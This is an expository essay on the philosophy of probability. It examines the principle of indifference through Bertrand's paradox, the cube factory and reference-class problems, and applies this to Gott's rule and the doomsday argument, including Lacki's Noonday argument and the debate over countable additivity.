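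Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) proves a similar theorem in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*. No probability distribution stays the same under every relabelling that cuts a range into pieces, stretches or shrinks them, and puts them back together in another order. He concludes that indifference always presupposes some notion of size, which must come from elsewhere.

### Bertrand's chords

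The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical puzzle of this kind in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. What is the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle? A chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the circle's centre, but we can be indifferent between chords in several ways.

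| Even spread over | The chord is long if | Probability | Density of the distance x from centre to chord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from centre to chord | the distance is less than 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Position of one end, with the other end fixed | the free end lies on the third of the circle opposite the fixed end | 1/3 | 2/(π√(1 − x²)) |
| Position of the midpoint within the circle | the midpoint lies in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 | 2x |

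The last column gives all three answers in terms of the same distance, converted with the change-of-variable formula. An even spread over midpoints, for example, puts very little credence on chords near the centre, because there is little area there.

Bertrand concluded that none of the answers is right or wrong and that the question is badly posed. Van Fraassen thinks this amounts to rejecting the principle of indifference. The principle was meant to supply a probability when nobody has said which variable to treat evenly, so it has no use if a question is badly posed until somebody does.

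### Finite lists have the same problem

The trouble also arises with finitely many possibilities. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (Churchill and Williams, 2026) uses finite sets of chords and makes every chord in a set equally likely. One set consists of all the chords that join pairs of evenly spaced points on the circle. As the number of points grows, the probability of a long chord approaches 1/3. Another set consists of the chords whose midpoints are evenly spaced along evenly spaced radii. The probability for this set approaches 1/2, though neither way of choosing the chords looks rigged.

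Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells a simpler example from Keynes. You have no idea what colour a book's cover is. You have no more reason to expect red than not-red, so you give red a credence of 1/2. But the same reasoning gives black and blue credences of 1/2 each, and the three credences then add up to 3/2.

Splitting a possible state of the world can also change what you should do. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, imagines two possible states, S1 and S2, about which you know nothing. Option A is worth 8 to you in S1 and 2 in S2, and option B is worth 1 in S1 and 7 in S2. If you give each state a credence of 1/2, A has an expected value of 5 and B has 4, so you should choose A. If you instead divide S2 into two states that differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the payoffs, and give each of the three states a credence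 of 1/3, the expected values become 4 for A and 5 for B, so you should choose B.

Gustafsson doesn't think this is a good reason to abandon indifference, because every plausible rule for choosing in ignorance has the same weakness. Suppose A is worth 2 in S1 and 1 in S2, while B is worth 1 in S1 and 2 in S2. By symmetry, you should be indifferent between them. If splitting S2 into two states makes no difference, you should still be indifferent when A is worth 2, 1 and 1 and B is worth 1, 2 and 2. Now add an option C, worth 2, 2 and 1. C is B with the first and last payoffs swapped, so you should be indifferent between B and C, and therefore between A and C. But C is better than A in the second state and equal to it in the others. This argument gives no way to decide how finely to divide the states.

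### Choosing a privileged partition

The obvious repair is to apply indifference only to one special way of dividing up the possibilities, usually the finest. Norton points out that doing this for two tossed coins relies on knowing that somebody tossed them fairly and independently. Given that knowledge, you should give a credence of 1/4 to each of the four outcomes, rather than 1/3 to each of no heads, one head and two heads, because one head can happen in two ways. If a collector has instead put two rare coins on display, one head and one tail may be by far the most likely arrangement, since visitors will want to see both sides.

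In the cube factory, there is no finest division to choose. You could divide the lengths into two equal parts, the areas into four or the volumes into eight, and the lowest part would always contain exactly the cubes with a side of at most 1/2. Dividing the kth power of the side in the same way gives 2ᵏ parts, so indifference over them gives a credence of 1/2ᵏ that the side is at most 1/2. You could make this credence as close to zero as you liked by choosing a large enough k.

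You could instead choose the most natural variable. Length may seem more basic than volume, but a factory could just as well set each cube's volume by weighing out the iron. In Norton's example of visible light, the wavelength intervals from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 are equally wide. In frequency, they run from 600 to 750 terahertz and from 430 to 500, so the first is more than twice as wide as the second. Physicists use both scales, and somebody who knows nothing about the colour of a book has no reason to prefer either.

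This repair works better when the possibilities have a smallest unit. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, and somebody has chosen one of the squares. If you are indifferent between rows, the single squares at the top and bottom get 1/5 each, and both are in the middle column, so that column gets at least 2/5. But if you are indifferent between columns, the middle column gets 1/5. Norton presents this as a contradiction within a finite system. A defender of the finest partition can reply that the squares are the units, so each gets 1/13 and the middle column gets 5/13.

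In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel (2024) also restricts where indifference applies, but bases the restriction on a more general epistemic principle. He describes his solution as in the spirit of Bertrand's.

### Invariance under the symmetries of the problem

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question had a single answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that you should be indifferent between equivalent problems instead of between outcomes. If a change makes no difference to the problem as stated, it should not change the probabilities.

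Bertrand's question doesn't mention the size or position of the circle, so the answer shouldn't depend on them. Suppose long straws are scattered over a floor with a circle drawn on it. If moving the circle slightly east makes no difference, the straws that point north must be equally dense at every position from west to east. Their distances from the centre are then evenly spread, and the probability of a long chord is 1/2. The 1/4 answer requires the straws to be sparse near the centre and dense near the edge. Straws scattered like that around one circle would not have the same pattern around another circle that overlapped it.

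To apply this method to cubes, you need to decide which changes make no difference. Van Fraassen considers changes in the unit of measurement. Only a density proportional to 1/x, the form that Gott adopted for totals, stays the same when you multiply every length x by a constant. Your credence that the side lies between a and b is then proportional to log b − log a. If you know that the side is between 1 and 3, your credence that it is at most 2 should be log 2/log 3, or 0.631. If you ask instead whether the area is at most 4, given that it is between 1 and 9, both logarithms double and the answer is still 0.631, as it is for volume.

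This removes the contradiction, but only if the cubes have a minimum size. In the original example, the side can be as close to zero as you like, so a density proportional to 1/x has infinite total weight. You could add a minimum, but your credences would then depend heavily on which minimum you chose. Your credence that the side is at most half the maximum would be 0.70 if the minimum is a tenth of the maximum, and 0.90 if it is a thousandth.

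The method also fails on a puzzle about wine and water. A glass holds 10 cc of liquid, with at least 1 cc of each, and the question is how probable it is that at least half the liquid is water. Applying the 1/x density to the proportion of water gives 0.267, but applying it to the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5. Applying it to the proportion of wine gives a probability of 0.267 that at least half is wine. The probabilities of "at least half water" and "at least half wine" then add up to only 0.534, although at least one of them must be true. Van Fraassen argues that the 1/x density gives consistent answers when quantities are multiplied or raised to powers, but that converting a proportion into a ratio also involves addition. Jaynes accepted that the ambiguity remained in this case, and that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine any probabilities until you specify which changes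 leave the problem the same.

Later critics doubt that Jaynes' method settles even Bertrand's problem. Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that the method can produce every answer that indifference can. In *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom (2020) argue that a related proposal, choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what you know, does no better with the chords and creates a further paradox.

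In 2014, Sassoli de Bianchi and Aerts proposed averaging over all the ways in which someone could throw a stick onto the circle. You divide the stick's possible positions into equal cells and average over every way of distributing probability among them. If you treat all rearrangements of the cells alike, each cell has the same average probability, so the probability of a long chord is 1/2. But the same method gives 1/3 if you draw the chord between two pebbles thrown onto the circumference, and 1/4 if you throw one pebble into the circle to mark the chord's midpoint.

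Shackel objected in his book that the average depends on how you label the chords. Sassoli de Bianchi now concedes this and proves it with his theorem about stretching and rearranging. He replies that the labelling isn't arbitrary, because the object you throw determines which positions count as equally large. That is reasonable for sticks and pebbles, but the cube factory involves no thrown object. Equal cells of length would give 1/2 and equal cells of volume 1/8, and you don't know enough about the factory to choose between them.

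### White's defence: the mistake is about the evidence

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), the philosopher Roger White defends the principle by showing that the contradiction arises without it. The principle requires only that you have equal credence in two possibilities if your evidence supports them equally. White thinks the error comes earlier, in judging what the evidence supports.

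Suppose you judge that your evidence supports "the square's side is at most 1/2" and "the side is more than 1/2" equally well, and that it also supports an area of at most 1/4 and an area between 1/4 and 1/2 equally well. The side is at most 1/2 exactly when the area is at most 1/4, so your evidence must support "the side is more than 1/2" and "the area is between 1/4 and 1/2" equally well. But a side of more than 1/2 means an area anywhere between 1/4 and 1. Unless your evidence rules out areas above 1/2, it must support that whole range better than its lowest third, so at least one of your two judgements is false. Giving up the principle of indifference wouldn't remove the conflict, because the argument doesn't involve credences.

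The argument assumes that equal support is transitive, so that if the evidence supports P and Q equally, and Q and R equally, it supports P and R equally. That is plausible when the support really is equal, but not when you can't say which possibility has more support. You may be unable to say whether your evidence better supports past life on Mars or rain in Paris a year from today. You may also be unable to compare past life on Mars with rain and thunder in Paris on that day. Yet your evidence clearly supports rain better than rain and thunder. If the cube factory is like this, you can consistently say that your evidence favours no length over another and no area over another. But then the fact that your evidence favours neither of two possibilities isn't a good enough reason to give them equal credence.

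White's defence therefore works only for a principle that requires positive evidence of equal support, which is much harder to establish than a lack of reason to prefer one possibility. The defence also leaves the original question unanswered, because it doesn't identify the false judgement. Meacham argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that the defence fails.

### Eva's version: comparing without numbers

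In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva gives up numerical credences and asks only which propositions you are more confident in. On one version of indifference, you should be equally confident in all the possibilities on any list about which you have no evidence. Norton had noted that this rule is consistent, but Eva thinks it is bad advice. Suppose the factory makes cubes with sides of up to two feet. You would have to be as confident that a face has an area between 1 and 2 square feet as that it has an area between 1 and 4. You would then refuse to pay even a cent to exchange a ticket that wins a million dollars if the area is in the narrower range for one that wins the same amount if it is in the wider range. Norton accepts the equal confidence and concludes that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance.

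Eva instead proposes making no comparison between possibilities about which you have no evidence. You don't judge "between 1 and 2" to be more likely than, less likely than or as likely as "between 2 and 3". This avoids the contradiction because a lack of comparison, unlike equal confidence, isn't transitive. You can still be more confident in the range from 1 to 4 than in the range from 1 to 2, since the wider range includes the narrower.

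Eva then adds the modest condition that if you are at least as confident in P as in Q, you should be at least as confident that Q is false as that P is false. He proves that someone with no evidence about anything can then be more confident in one proposition than another only if the second logically implies the first but not the reverse. In the cube factory case, you therefore have no opinion about whether the side is more likely to be below half the maximum than above it.

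He also argues that people in this state can learn. Suppose either all the marbles in an urn are green or one in ten is. You make no comparison between these hypotheses, but you are more confident in "all green, and I will draw a green marble" than in "one in ten, and I will draw a green marble". When you draw a green marble, you become more confident that they are all green. But you could compare those two outcomes before drawing only because you already knew the proportions. If your comparisons were purely logical at first, they would remain so after any observation, and you could only rule possibilities out.

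Eva's principle is the most consistent of these repairs but gives the least guidance. If you applied it to birth ranks, you wouldn't compare how likely you are to be number 7 with how likely you are to be number 8. You would then have no likelihood of 1/N, so you couldn't do the doomsday calculation.

### What this implies for a list of ranks

A change of variable can make an even spread over lengths uneven, but it can't do this to the 1/N rule, because people are separate items rather than points in a continuous range. If you number people backwards from the last birth, or replace every rank with its square, each of the N people still gets a credence of 1/N. An even spread is also the only one that stays the same however you swap the N items.

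Indifference also requires that exchanging two items leave your evidence unchanged. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) defines indifference in terms of such exchanges and works out when they determine a probability. If an urn holds three balls, each black or white, with at least one of each colour, there are six possible arrangements. You can turn any of them into any other by exchanging balls, colours or both, so each has a probability of 1/6. If there are two balls and you have no other information, there are four arrangements, but no exchange turns a matching pair into a mixed one. Two whites must be as probable as two blacks, and the two mixed arrangements must be equally probable, but the probability that the balls match could be anything.

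In another example from the same work, a trial can succeed or fail, and indifference gives each result a probability of 1/2. If you add that success is good, the two results are no longer interchangeable, and indifference doesn't give a number. To recover 1/2, you have to assume that the goodness of success has no bearing on whether it happens. Ranks come with similar information, since nobody came before the first person and nobody will come after the last. The defender of the 1/N rule has to assume that facts like these have no bearing on which rank is yours.

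You also have to accept individual people as the units. People are a more natural unit than any division of lengths, since everybody has exactly one rank and a person, like a square on Norton's board, doesn't divide into smaller ones. But a list of the centuries in which people are born is also finite and complete, and you can shuffle it just as freely. If a billion people were born in one century and ten billion in another, equal credence in the two centuries would make each rank in the smaller century ten times as probable as each rank in the larger one. To justify the 1/N rule, you therefore need a reason to count people instead of centuries, and you can't get one from finiteness, since both lists are finite.

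## Counting positions by births, years or lives

To apply indifference to your place in history, you have to decide what counts as a place. You could give equal credence to every birth rank, to every year in which humans exist, or to every moment of somebody's experience. Each choice can be described as treating nobody's position as special. But far more people live in some periods than in others, so an even spread over one scale is uneven over the others, just as an even spread over the lengths of cubes is uneven over their volumes. By the Population Reference Bureau's figures, the last 2,000 years make up about 1% of the time since 190,000 BCE but contain more than half of all births.

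### Gott's rule on three scales

Gott's rule puts the future between 1/39 and 39 times the past with 95% confidence, and it works for any quantity that accumulates from a beginning to an end. Let f be the fraction of the eventual total accumulated so far. The future is more than k times the past exactly when f is less than 1/(k + 1). If you spread your credence evenly over f from 0 to 1, the probability that f is below this threshold is also 1/(k + 1), which is 2.5% when k is 39.

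A 50% range leaves out a quarter at each end, so k is 3. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he used this version at the Berlin Wall, telling a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years.

He later tested the 95% version on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that were running on the day his *Nature* paper came out. By 1997, 36 of them had closed, all within their ranges. *Kiss of the Spider Woman*, for example, had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, 32 times as long. A theatre has the same number of seats every night, so it hardly matters whether you count nights or tickets, and the rule's success with plays doesn't show which scale to use for a growing population.

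For humanity, the table applies the factor of 39 to three scales. The birth figures are Bostrom's. The third scale counts person-years, each a year lived by one person. A forum post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), estimates that people have lived 1 to 2 trillion person-years so far, and the table uses 1.5 trillion. The table converts everything into years using an assumed future population of 12 billion people who each live for 80 years, or 150 million births a year.

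| Scale | Amount so far | 95% range for the amount to come | The same range in years | Future with even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 200,000 years |
| Births | 60 billion | 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion | 10 to 15,600 | 400 years |
| Person-years | 1.5 trillion | 38 billion to 58.5 trillion | 3 to 4,900 | 125 years |

The range for births is 500 times shorter than the range for years at both ends, because the assumed future rate of 150 million births a year is 500 times the past average of 300,000 (60 billion births in 200,000 years). If the birth rate were constant, the two ranges would agree. The person-year range is shorter still because, on these figures, people so far have lived an average of 25 years, while future people would live for 80.

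The first two ranges overlap only between 5,100 and 15,600 years. If you count years, you should be 97.5% confident that humanity will last more than another 5,100 years. If you count births, you should be only 7% confident of it. The uncertainty about how many people have lived so far makes much less difference. With 100 billion past births instead of 60 billion, the range from counting births becomes 17 to 26,000 years.

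The range for births limits the number of future people, not how long humanity will last. *The Doomsday Argument* points out that the range is compatible with survival for millions of years if the population falls drastically or people live much longer. A population of one million people living 80 years each would have 12,500 births a year and would take 187 million years to reach the upper end of the range.

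### The case for births

You have exactly one birth rank and exactly one year of birth, so you need a further reason to spread your credence over ranks and not years. One reason is that a year in which nobody is born can't be your year of birth, so it must get no credence. If all the other years count equally, a year with one birth gets the same credence as a year with 130 million. The only person born in the first year would then get 130 million times as much credence as each person born in the second. Counting births avoids this jump, because the credence you give to a year grows with the number of people born in it.

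Simpson (2016) similarly argues in *Apocalypse Now?* that if amnesia made you forget where you were born, you should give each country credence in proportion to its number of births. If you gave every country the same credence, your credences would change whenever a country split in two.

Simpson also shows that you can't be neutral about groups and about people at the same time. About half of all countries are bigger than Slovakia, which has 5.4 million people, but the median person lives in Pakistan, which has 192 million. If you are indifferent between countries, you are 50% confident that yours is bigger than Slovakia, and if you are indifferent between people, you are 50% confident that it is bigger than Pakistan. Holding both views leaves you no credence for countries between the two in size, although 48% of the world's people live in them. The same problem arises for centuries with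 small and large populations.

Gott's own reasoning also supports counting by births. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he derives a total lifetime for the species of 0.2 million to 8 million years, assuming only that you are a random intelligent observer. But in *A grim reckoning*, Gott says that you probably live in a high-population century, because most people are born in such centuries. If so, you shouldn't spread your credence evenly over the years.

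The effect can be large. A population might start with ten people, double every 500 years for 15,000 years, and then die out at about 10 billion. The last 2.5% of this history, 375 years, would contain about 40% of all the people who ever lived. If everyone applied Gott's rule to years, only about 60% would be right, and nearly all the others would expect a longer future than there was. If everyone applied it to births, 95% would be right, however the population grew.

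This assumes that each person makes one forecast. If the population instead appointed one historian a year to make a forecast, 95% of them would be right if they counted years. But the doomsday argument is about a person's uncertainty over which human they are, so it makes more sense to count people than years.

### The case for moments

One could instead count the occasions for asking about one's place in history, since longer lives contain more of them. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom calls a brief stretch of an observer's life an observer-moment. His strong self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

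Bostrom supports counting moments with the case of a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. At any point, the man should be 2/3 confident that he is in Room 1. Bostrom thinks this also holds if two different people spend the two hours and the one hour, and neither can tell how long they have been there. If they bet every five minutes on which room they are in, they place 24 bets in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2, so the fair odds are two to one. But if each person bets only once, the fair odds are even. The betting argument therefore supports counting moments only if you have already decided that people should bet in proportion to how long they stay.

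As the forum post points out, person-years are easier to calculate than births because you need only population sizes, not the birth rates that demographers disagree about. But your birth rank is the same at 70 as it was at 20, so it identifies you among people, not among the moments of your life. It is also odd to count each year of an infant's life as an occasion for asking about human extinction. If you count only the moments when somebody does ask, you get a much shorter history. A commenter on the post guesses that perhaps 10,000 people have understood the doomsday argument since 1983, and infers that there are only about ten years left.

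Bostrom uses observer-moments to avoid the doomsday shift. In Incubator, the machine creates a black-bearded man and, if the coin lands heads, a white-bearded man too. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the light on. If all these moments belong to one class, a man knows he has a black beard in half of them if the coin landed tails, and in a quarter if it landed heads. Someone who sees a black beard should then be 2/3 confident in tails, as before. But if the moments of seeing a black beard form their own class, every moment in that class has the same evidence whichever way the coin landed, so credence in tails stays at 1/2. Similarly, if your class contains only people who know they have your rank, learning your rank doesn't favour a small total.

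In the dark, you should be 1/2 confident in heads and 3/4 confident that your beard is black. On Bostrom's proposal, once the light comes on, your credence in heads will be 1/2 if your beard is black and 1 if it is white. The weighted average is 5/8, so you can expect your credence in heads to rise. Bostrom thinks it can be reasonable to use different reference classes at moments when you have different information, but he has to give up the usual requirement that your present credence equal your expected future credence.

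### Who belongs in the count

Anyone who counts births must also decide whose births to count. Neal considers this choice the biggest problem with the doomsday argument. The reference class could be *Homo sapiens*, the genus *Homo* or all the great apes, and it might or might not include descendants with computers in their brains. He thinks it ridiculous that a judgement about who counts as human should affect whether you expect people to colonise the galaxy.

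Another of his examples is less damaging. Suppose archaeologists discover that 100 billion more people lived in ancient China than anyone had thought. Your rank rises from 60 billion to 160 billion, the smaller of the two totals you are considering rises from 100 billion to 200 billion, and the larger stays at 100 trillion. The odds in favour of the larger total improve from 1:1,000 to 1:500. Neal doubts that Chinese archaeology should have this effect. But if you accept the 1/N rule, you should expect it. The odds would shift in the same way if you learned that the smaller of two urns held twice as many balls as you had thought.

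Changing the unit can even reverse the conclusion. Neal suggests counting intellectual communities instead of people. There were many separate communities in the past, and there is one now. There would be many again if civilisation collapsed and people survived, while a civilisation that colonised the galaxy would probably remain a single community. Suppose there have been 1,000 communities so far, and the total would rise to 10,000 after a collapse but stay at 1,000 with colonisation. The 1/N rule then favours colonisation by a factor of ten.

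*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* gives a simpler case. God creates ten humans in Rooms 1 to 10 and tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he also creates 990 chimpanzees in Rooms 11 to 1,000. You are one of the humans. You should be 99% confident in heads if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, and 50% confident if they don't. So you need to settle whether chimpanzees count, even though you know you aren't one.

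Leslie thought you could choose the reference class to suit your question, just as you decide what to call red before calculating how many red balls an urn holds. Simpson agrees, and compares birth rank with latitude. He was born at about 56° north, and could count the people born further south among Scots, Britons, Europeans or everybody. Each count gives a reasonable estimate of how many members of that class were born further north. Simpson warns only against choosing a class because it starts at a recent landmark. For example, the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons isn't a reason to expect the end soon.

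This works as long as each class is used to answer a question about that class. Bostrom objects that two classes can give different answers to the same question. In his example, you are 25% confident that humanity will end before 2100, and certain that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out when everyone else does. You could count your position among all humans or only among the people who know about the discovery.

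Suppose that 60 billion people have been born, that one billion of them have known about DNA, and that your prior credence in humanity ending before 2100 is 25%. Ten billion more people will be born if the end comes before 2100, and 640 billion if it comes later, and all of them will learn about DNA. The total number of humans is then either 70 billion or 700 billion, so your birth rank is 10 times as probable if the end comes early, and your credence in an early end rises to 77%. If you count only people who know about DNA, the total is either 11 billion or 641 billion, so the factor is 58 and your credence rises to 95%. Leslie replied that you should lower your prior when you use a narrow reference class, but Bostrom objects that both calculations are about the same event, so they should have the same prior.

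### *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*

Brewer and colleagues claim that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion, provided the class is large enough for the question. Their argument relies on multiplying proportions. The share of the world's people who were born in Sydney is the share born in Australia times the share of Australians born in Sydney. Similarly, your share of the genus *Homo* is the share of the genus that is *Homo sapiens* times your share of *Homo sapiens*.

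Brewer and colleagues do the doomsday calculation twice for Alice, who knows her rank k within *Homo sapiens*. Let S be the total number of *Homo sapiens*, H the total for the genus *Homo*, and f = S/H. If Alice counts herself among *Homo sapiens*, the likelihood is 1/S, or 1/(fH). If she counts herself among all of *Homo*, it is 1/H. Both are zero if S is less than k. Otherwise they differ only by a factor of 1/f, which Brewer and colleagues say you can ignore when estimating H but may need to keep when estimating S or f.

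You can ignore a factor only if it is the same for every hypothesis you are comparing, but f gets closer to 1 the longer *Homo sapiens* lasts, because the other species of *Homo* are extinct. Suppose the other species had 100 billion members in total, and return to the choice between 200 billion and 200 trillion *Homo sapiens*, with a prior of 5% for the smaller number. If you count only *Homo sapiens*, the likelihoods differ by a factor of 1,000 and your credence in the smaller number rises to 98.1%. If you count the whole genus, the totals are 300 billion and 200.1 trillion, the likelihoods differ by a factor of 667, and your credence rises to 97.2%.

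The multiplication rule explains the gap. If you start from the genus, the fact that you are *Homo sapiens* and not a Neanderthal is evidence for the larger number, because *Homo sapiens* then makes up more of the genus. This evidence lowers the prior for the smaller number from 5% to 3.4%. Using 3.4% as the prior for the narrow class gives 97.2% again. Bostrom's DNA example works the same way. Knowing about DNA is more typical of humans if humanity lasts longer, so it lowers the prior for an early end from 25% to 5.4%. The factor of 58 then gives 77% instead of 95%. Leslie was therefore right that a narrower class needs a different prior, and the multiplication rule gives its value.

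This makes the two classes consistent, but you have to know which class your original prior belongs to. In the *Homo* example this matters little, since 97.2% and 98.1% are nearly the same. But suppose you count yourself among observers in general, including 100 trillion animals that exist on either hypothesis. The totals are then 100.2 trillion and 300 trillion, so the factor is only 3 and your credence in the smaller number of humans rises from 5% to 14%. If the number of other observers is vast compared with any possible number of humans, your rank has almost no effect on your credence.

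You would also get 14% from the narrow class if you first lowered your prior from 5% to 0.016% because you are human and not some other animal. But the 5% came from thinking about wars and asteroids, which doesn't determine whether you had already taken your species into account. Brewer and colleagues have shown that a single consistent set of credences can't give contradictory answers. The reference class problem remains, as a problem about which prior to start from.

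Their proviso that the class must be large enough also matters, because if Alice's class contains only herself, the factor of 1/N disappears and she gets the same result as Neal. Brewer and colleagues regard this as a mistake, since without that factor the method can favour theories with many observers too strongly. Neal defends that preference in some cases.

### The Noonday argument

In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) accepts for the sake of argument that births are the right scale, and asks why Gott's rule excludes the beginning and end of history instead of some other part. In his parable, a teacher tells a student that because Copernicus taught us we are not at the centre of things, it would be surprising if as many people were still to be born as have been born already. The teacher excludes the middle 5% of history, just as Gott excludes the first and last 2.5%.

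From 109 billion past births, the teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number of future births is either below 98 billion or above 119 billion. The number may be zero or many trillions. (The exact limits are 19/21 and 21/19 of the number of past births, or about 99 and 120 billion.)

If you are equally likely to be anywhere among all births, the teacher's statement is just as well supported as Gott's. You could also exclude the 5% of positions closest to one third of the way through, or to any other point. So the idea that it would be strange to live near the beginning doesn't justify Gott's range, because any equally small group of positions chosen in advance is just as unlikely to include yours.

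Lacki attributes the force of the doomsday argument to the factor of 1/N. With the prior that Gott later adopted, the probability that the total exceeds m times your rank is 1/m. Totals above 40 times your rank then have a probability of 2.5%, whether or not your 95% range includes them. The teacher's range includes them, but they account for hardly any of its probability. The narrowest 95% range of totals runs from your rank to 20 times your rank.

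Since the 1/N factor doesn't depend on the order of births, Lacki argues that you could equally use it against the existence of other minds. Suppose your initial credence in solipsism, the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being, is one in a billion. The probability of being you is 1 if solipsism is true, and one in 100 billion if 100 billion other people have been conscious. Your credence in solipsism should then rise to 99%. The result is more extreme if you count moments instead of people. If a moment lasts 100 seconds and the average life lasts ten years, each life contains about 3 million moments, and the factor in favour of the hypothesis that only your present moment exists is about 3 × 10¹⁷.

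Lacki's solution is fine-graining, which means dividing each hypothesis into detailed versions that specify who observes what. Solipsism doesn't specify which person is the conscious one, so it divides into 100 billion versions, one for each person, and only one of them fits your evidence. Your evidence therefore counts against solipsism by the same factor of 100 billion as it does against its rival, and your credence in solipsism stays at one in a billion.

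Ordinary sampling still works after fine-graining. Suppose an urn holds either one ball or ten, numbered from 1, and you give each hypothesis 50% credence. The ten-ball hypothesis splits into ten versions, one for each ball you might draw, with 5% credence each. If you draw ball 1, only the one-ball hypothesis and one of the ten-ball versions remain, so the odds are 50 to 5, or ten to one, in favor of one ball.

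For birth ranks, Lacki replaces "I am the 109 billionth human" with a statement that anybody could make, such as "a probability scientist called Mary is the 109 billionth human". A short human history and a long one both contain a 109 billionth human, so that person's existence doesn't favour either. Lacki concludes that you can't apply the doomsday argument to yourself, although an outsider who picked a human at random and learned their rank could use it.

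Fine-graining gives this result only because Lacki refuses to divide a history further according to which of its people is you. If you do divide it that way, a history with N people has N versions, and equal credence in each gives 1/N again. Lacki refuses because these versions would be physically identical and differ only in a fact about your own viewpoint, and he thinks such facts can't be evidence about the physical world.

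## A uniform prior over totals, with and without an upper limit

To forecast the total, you need a prior over the possible values of N as well as the 1/N rule. If you have no reason to favour one total over another, the principle of indifference seems to imply that you should give every whole number the same credence. A total of 200 billion would then start out as probable as 200 trillion.

### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

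Without an upper limit, a uniform prior over totals is like an infinite lottery with one ticket for each total. De Finetti thought such a lottery made sense and that every ticket could have the same chance of winning.

But Weatherson's example of Morgan and her copies showed that equal credences in infinitely many possibilities can't add up to 1, so the lottery violates countable additivity.

De Finetti blamed the axiom of countable additivity. If the credences add up to 1, some finite batch of tickets must account for 99% of the total, and he found it strange that a formal rule should force this on somebody who sees no difference between the tickets. For human totals, the axiom implies that for some number, which it doesn't specify, you are 99% confident that fewer people than that will ever live.

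De Finetti gave each ticket a credence of zero and required additivity only for finite sets of tickets. As the University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox* points out, every finite set of tickets then has probability zero too. A prior meant to express ignorance about how many people there will be would therefore make you certain, before taking your rank into account, that N is finite but larger than any number you could name.

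Giving every total zero credence could also lose you money. You should then be willing to give away a ticket that pays £1 if a particular total is correct. If you do this for every total, exactly one ticket pays out, and you lose £1 whatever happens. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, argues that you can avoid this by refusing to put a price on any single ticket. You can still be willing to swap a bet on one ticket for an equal bet on another, which is enough to treat them as equally probable. Because you have no credences in single tickets to add up, countable additivity doesn't apply. For totals, this would let you say that, given your rank, 200 billion is a thousand times as probable as 200 trillion, but not how probable either is.

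Bartha also requires a real symmetry between the tickets, and he gives an example without one. Someone receives a series of reports, each a 1 or a 0, and wonders when the first 0 will come. For it to be the thousandth report, the previous 999 must all be 1s, whereas for it to be the tenth, only the previous nine must be. These hypotheses differ in more than their labels, so he sees no reason to treat them alike. Hypotheses about totals differ in the same way, since for N to be 200 trillion, humanity has to reach 200 billion births and then another 199.8 trillion. So Bartha's defence of the infinite lottery gives little support to a uniform prior over totals.

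### The cost of giving up countable additivity

If you drop countable additivity, a uniform prior with no upper limit leads to conflicting credences in the claim that N is more than twenty times your rank. Given any particular total, your credence should be below 5%, because fewer than one in twenty people have a rank low enough to make the claim true. But given any particular rank, the prior makes you certain of the claim, because almost all of the possible totals are far larger than twenty times that rank.

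If you settle on 5% as the probability that N is more than twenty times your rank, somebody can exploit you. You would gladly sell for 10p a ticket that pays £1 if N is that large. Whatever your rank turns out to be, learning it makes you certain that the ticket will pay, so you buy it back for 99p. You have lost 89p, and you could have predicted the loss. It would have been worth paying 50p beforehand not to be told your rank. *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers* lists paying not to see data and reasoning to a foregone conclusion among the peculiar consequences of merely finite additivity.

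The general problem is called non-conglomerability, and it occurs when your credence in a claim lies outside the range of credences you could have after learning which item on some complete list is true. Lecture notes from MIT give an example with square numbers. They define the probability of a set of whole numbers as the limit, as n grows, of the share of the numbers up to n that belong to the set. The share of squares shrinks toward zero, so their probability is zero. But you can pair each square with a different non-square (1 with 2, 4 with 3, 9 with 5, and so on) so that every number belongs to exactly one pair. If you learn which pair contains the winning number, your credence that it is a square rises from 0 to 1/2, whichever pair it is.

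The statistician Lester Dubins found a similar case. A fair coin toss decides how to pick a positive whole number. If it lands heads, the number comes from an infinite fair lottery. If it lands tails, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every number has a positive probability given tails and zero probability given heads. So whichever number you see, you should become certain that the coin landed tails, although your credence in tails was 1/2 before you looked. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, argues for a rule that is much weaker than countable additivity but still blocks this paradox and rules out the infinite fair lottery. He leaves open whether we should accept countable additivity itself.

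Another idea is to give each ticket an infinitesimal credence, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Pruss (2012) argues that this doesn't help, because there will still be a claim and a list of possibilities where learning which possibility is true is bound to lower your credence in the claim.

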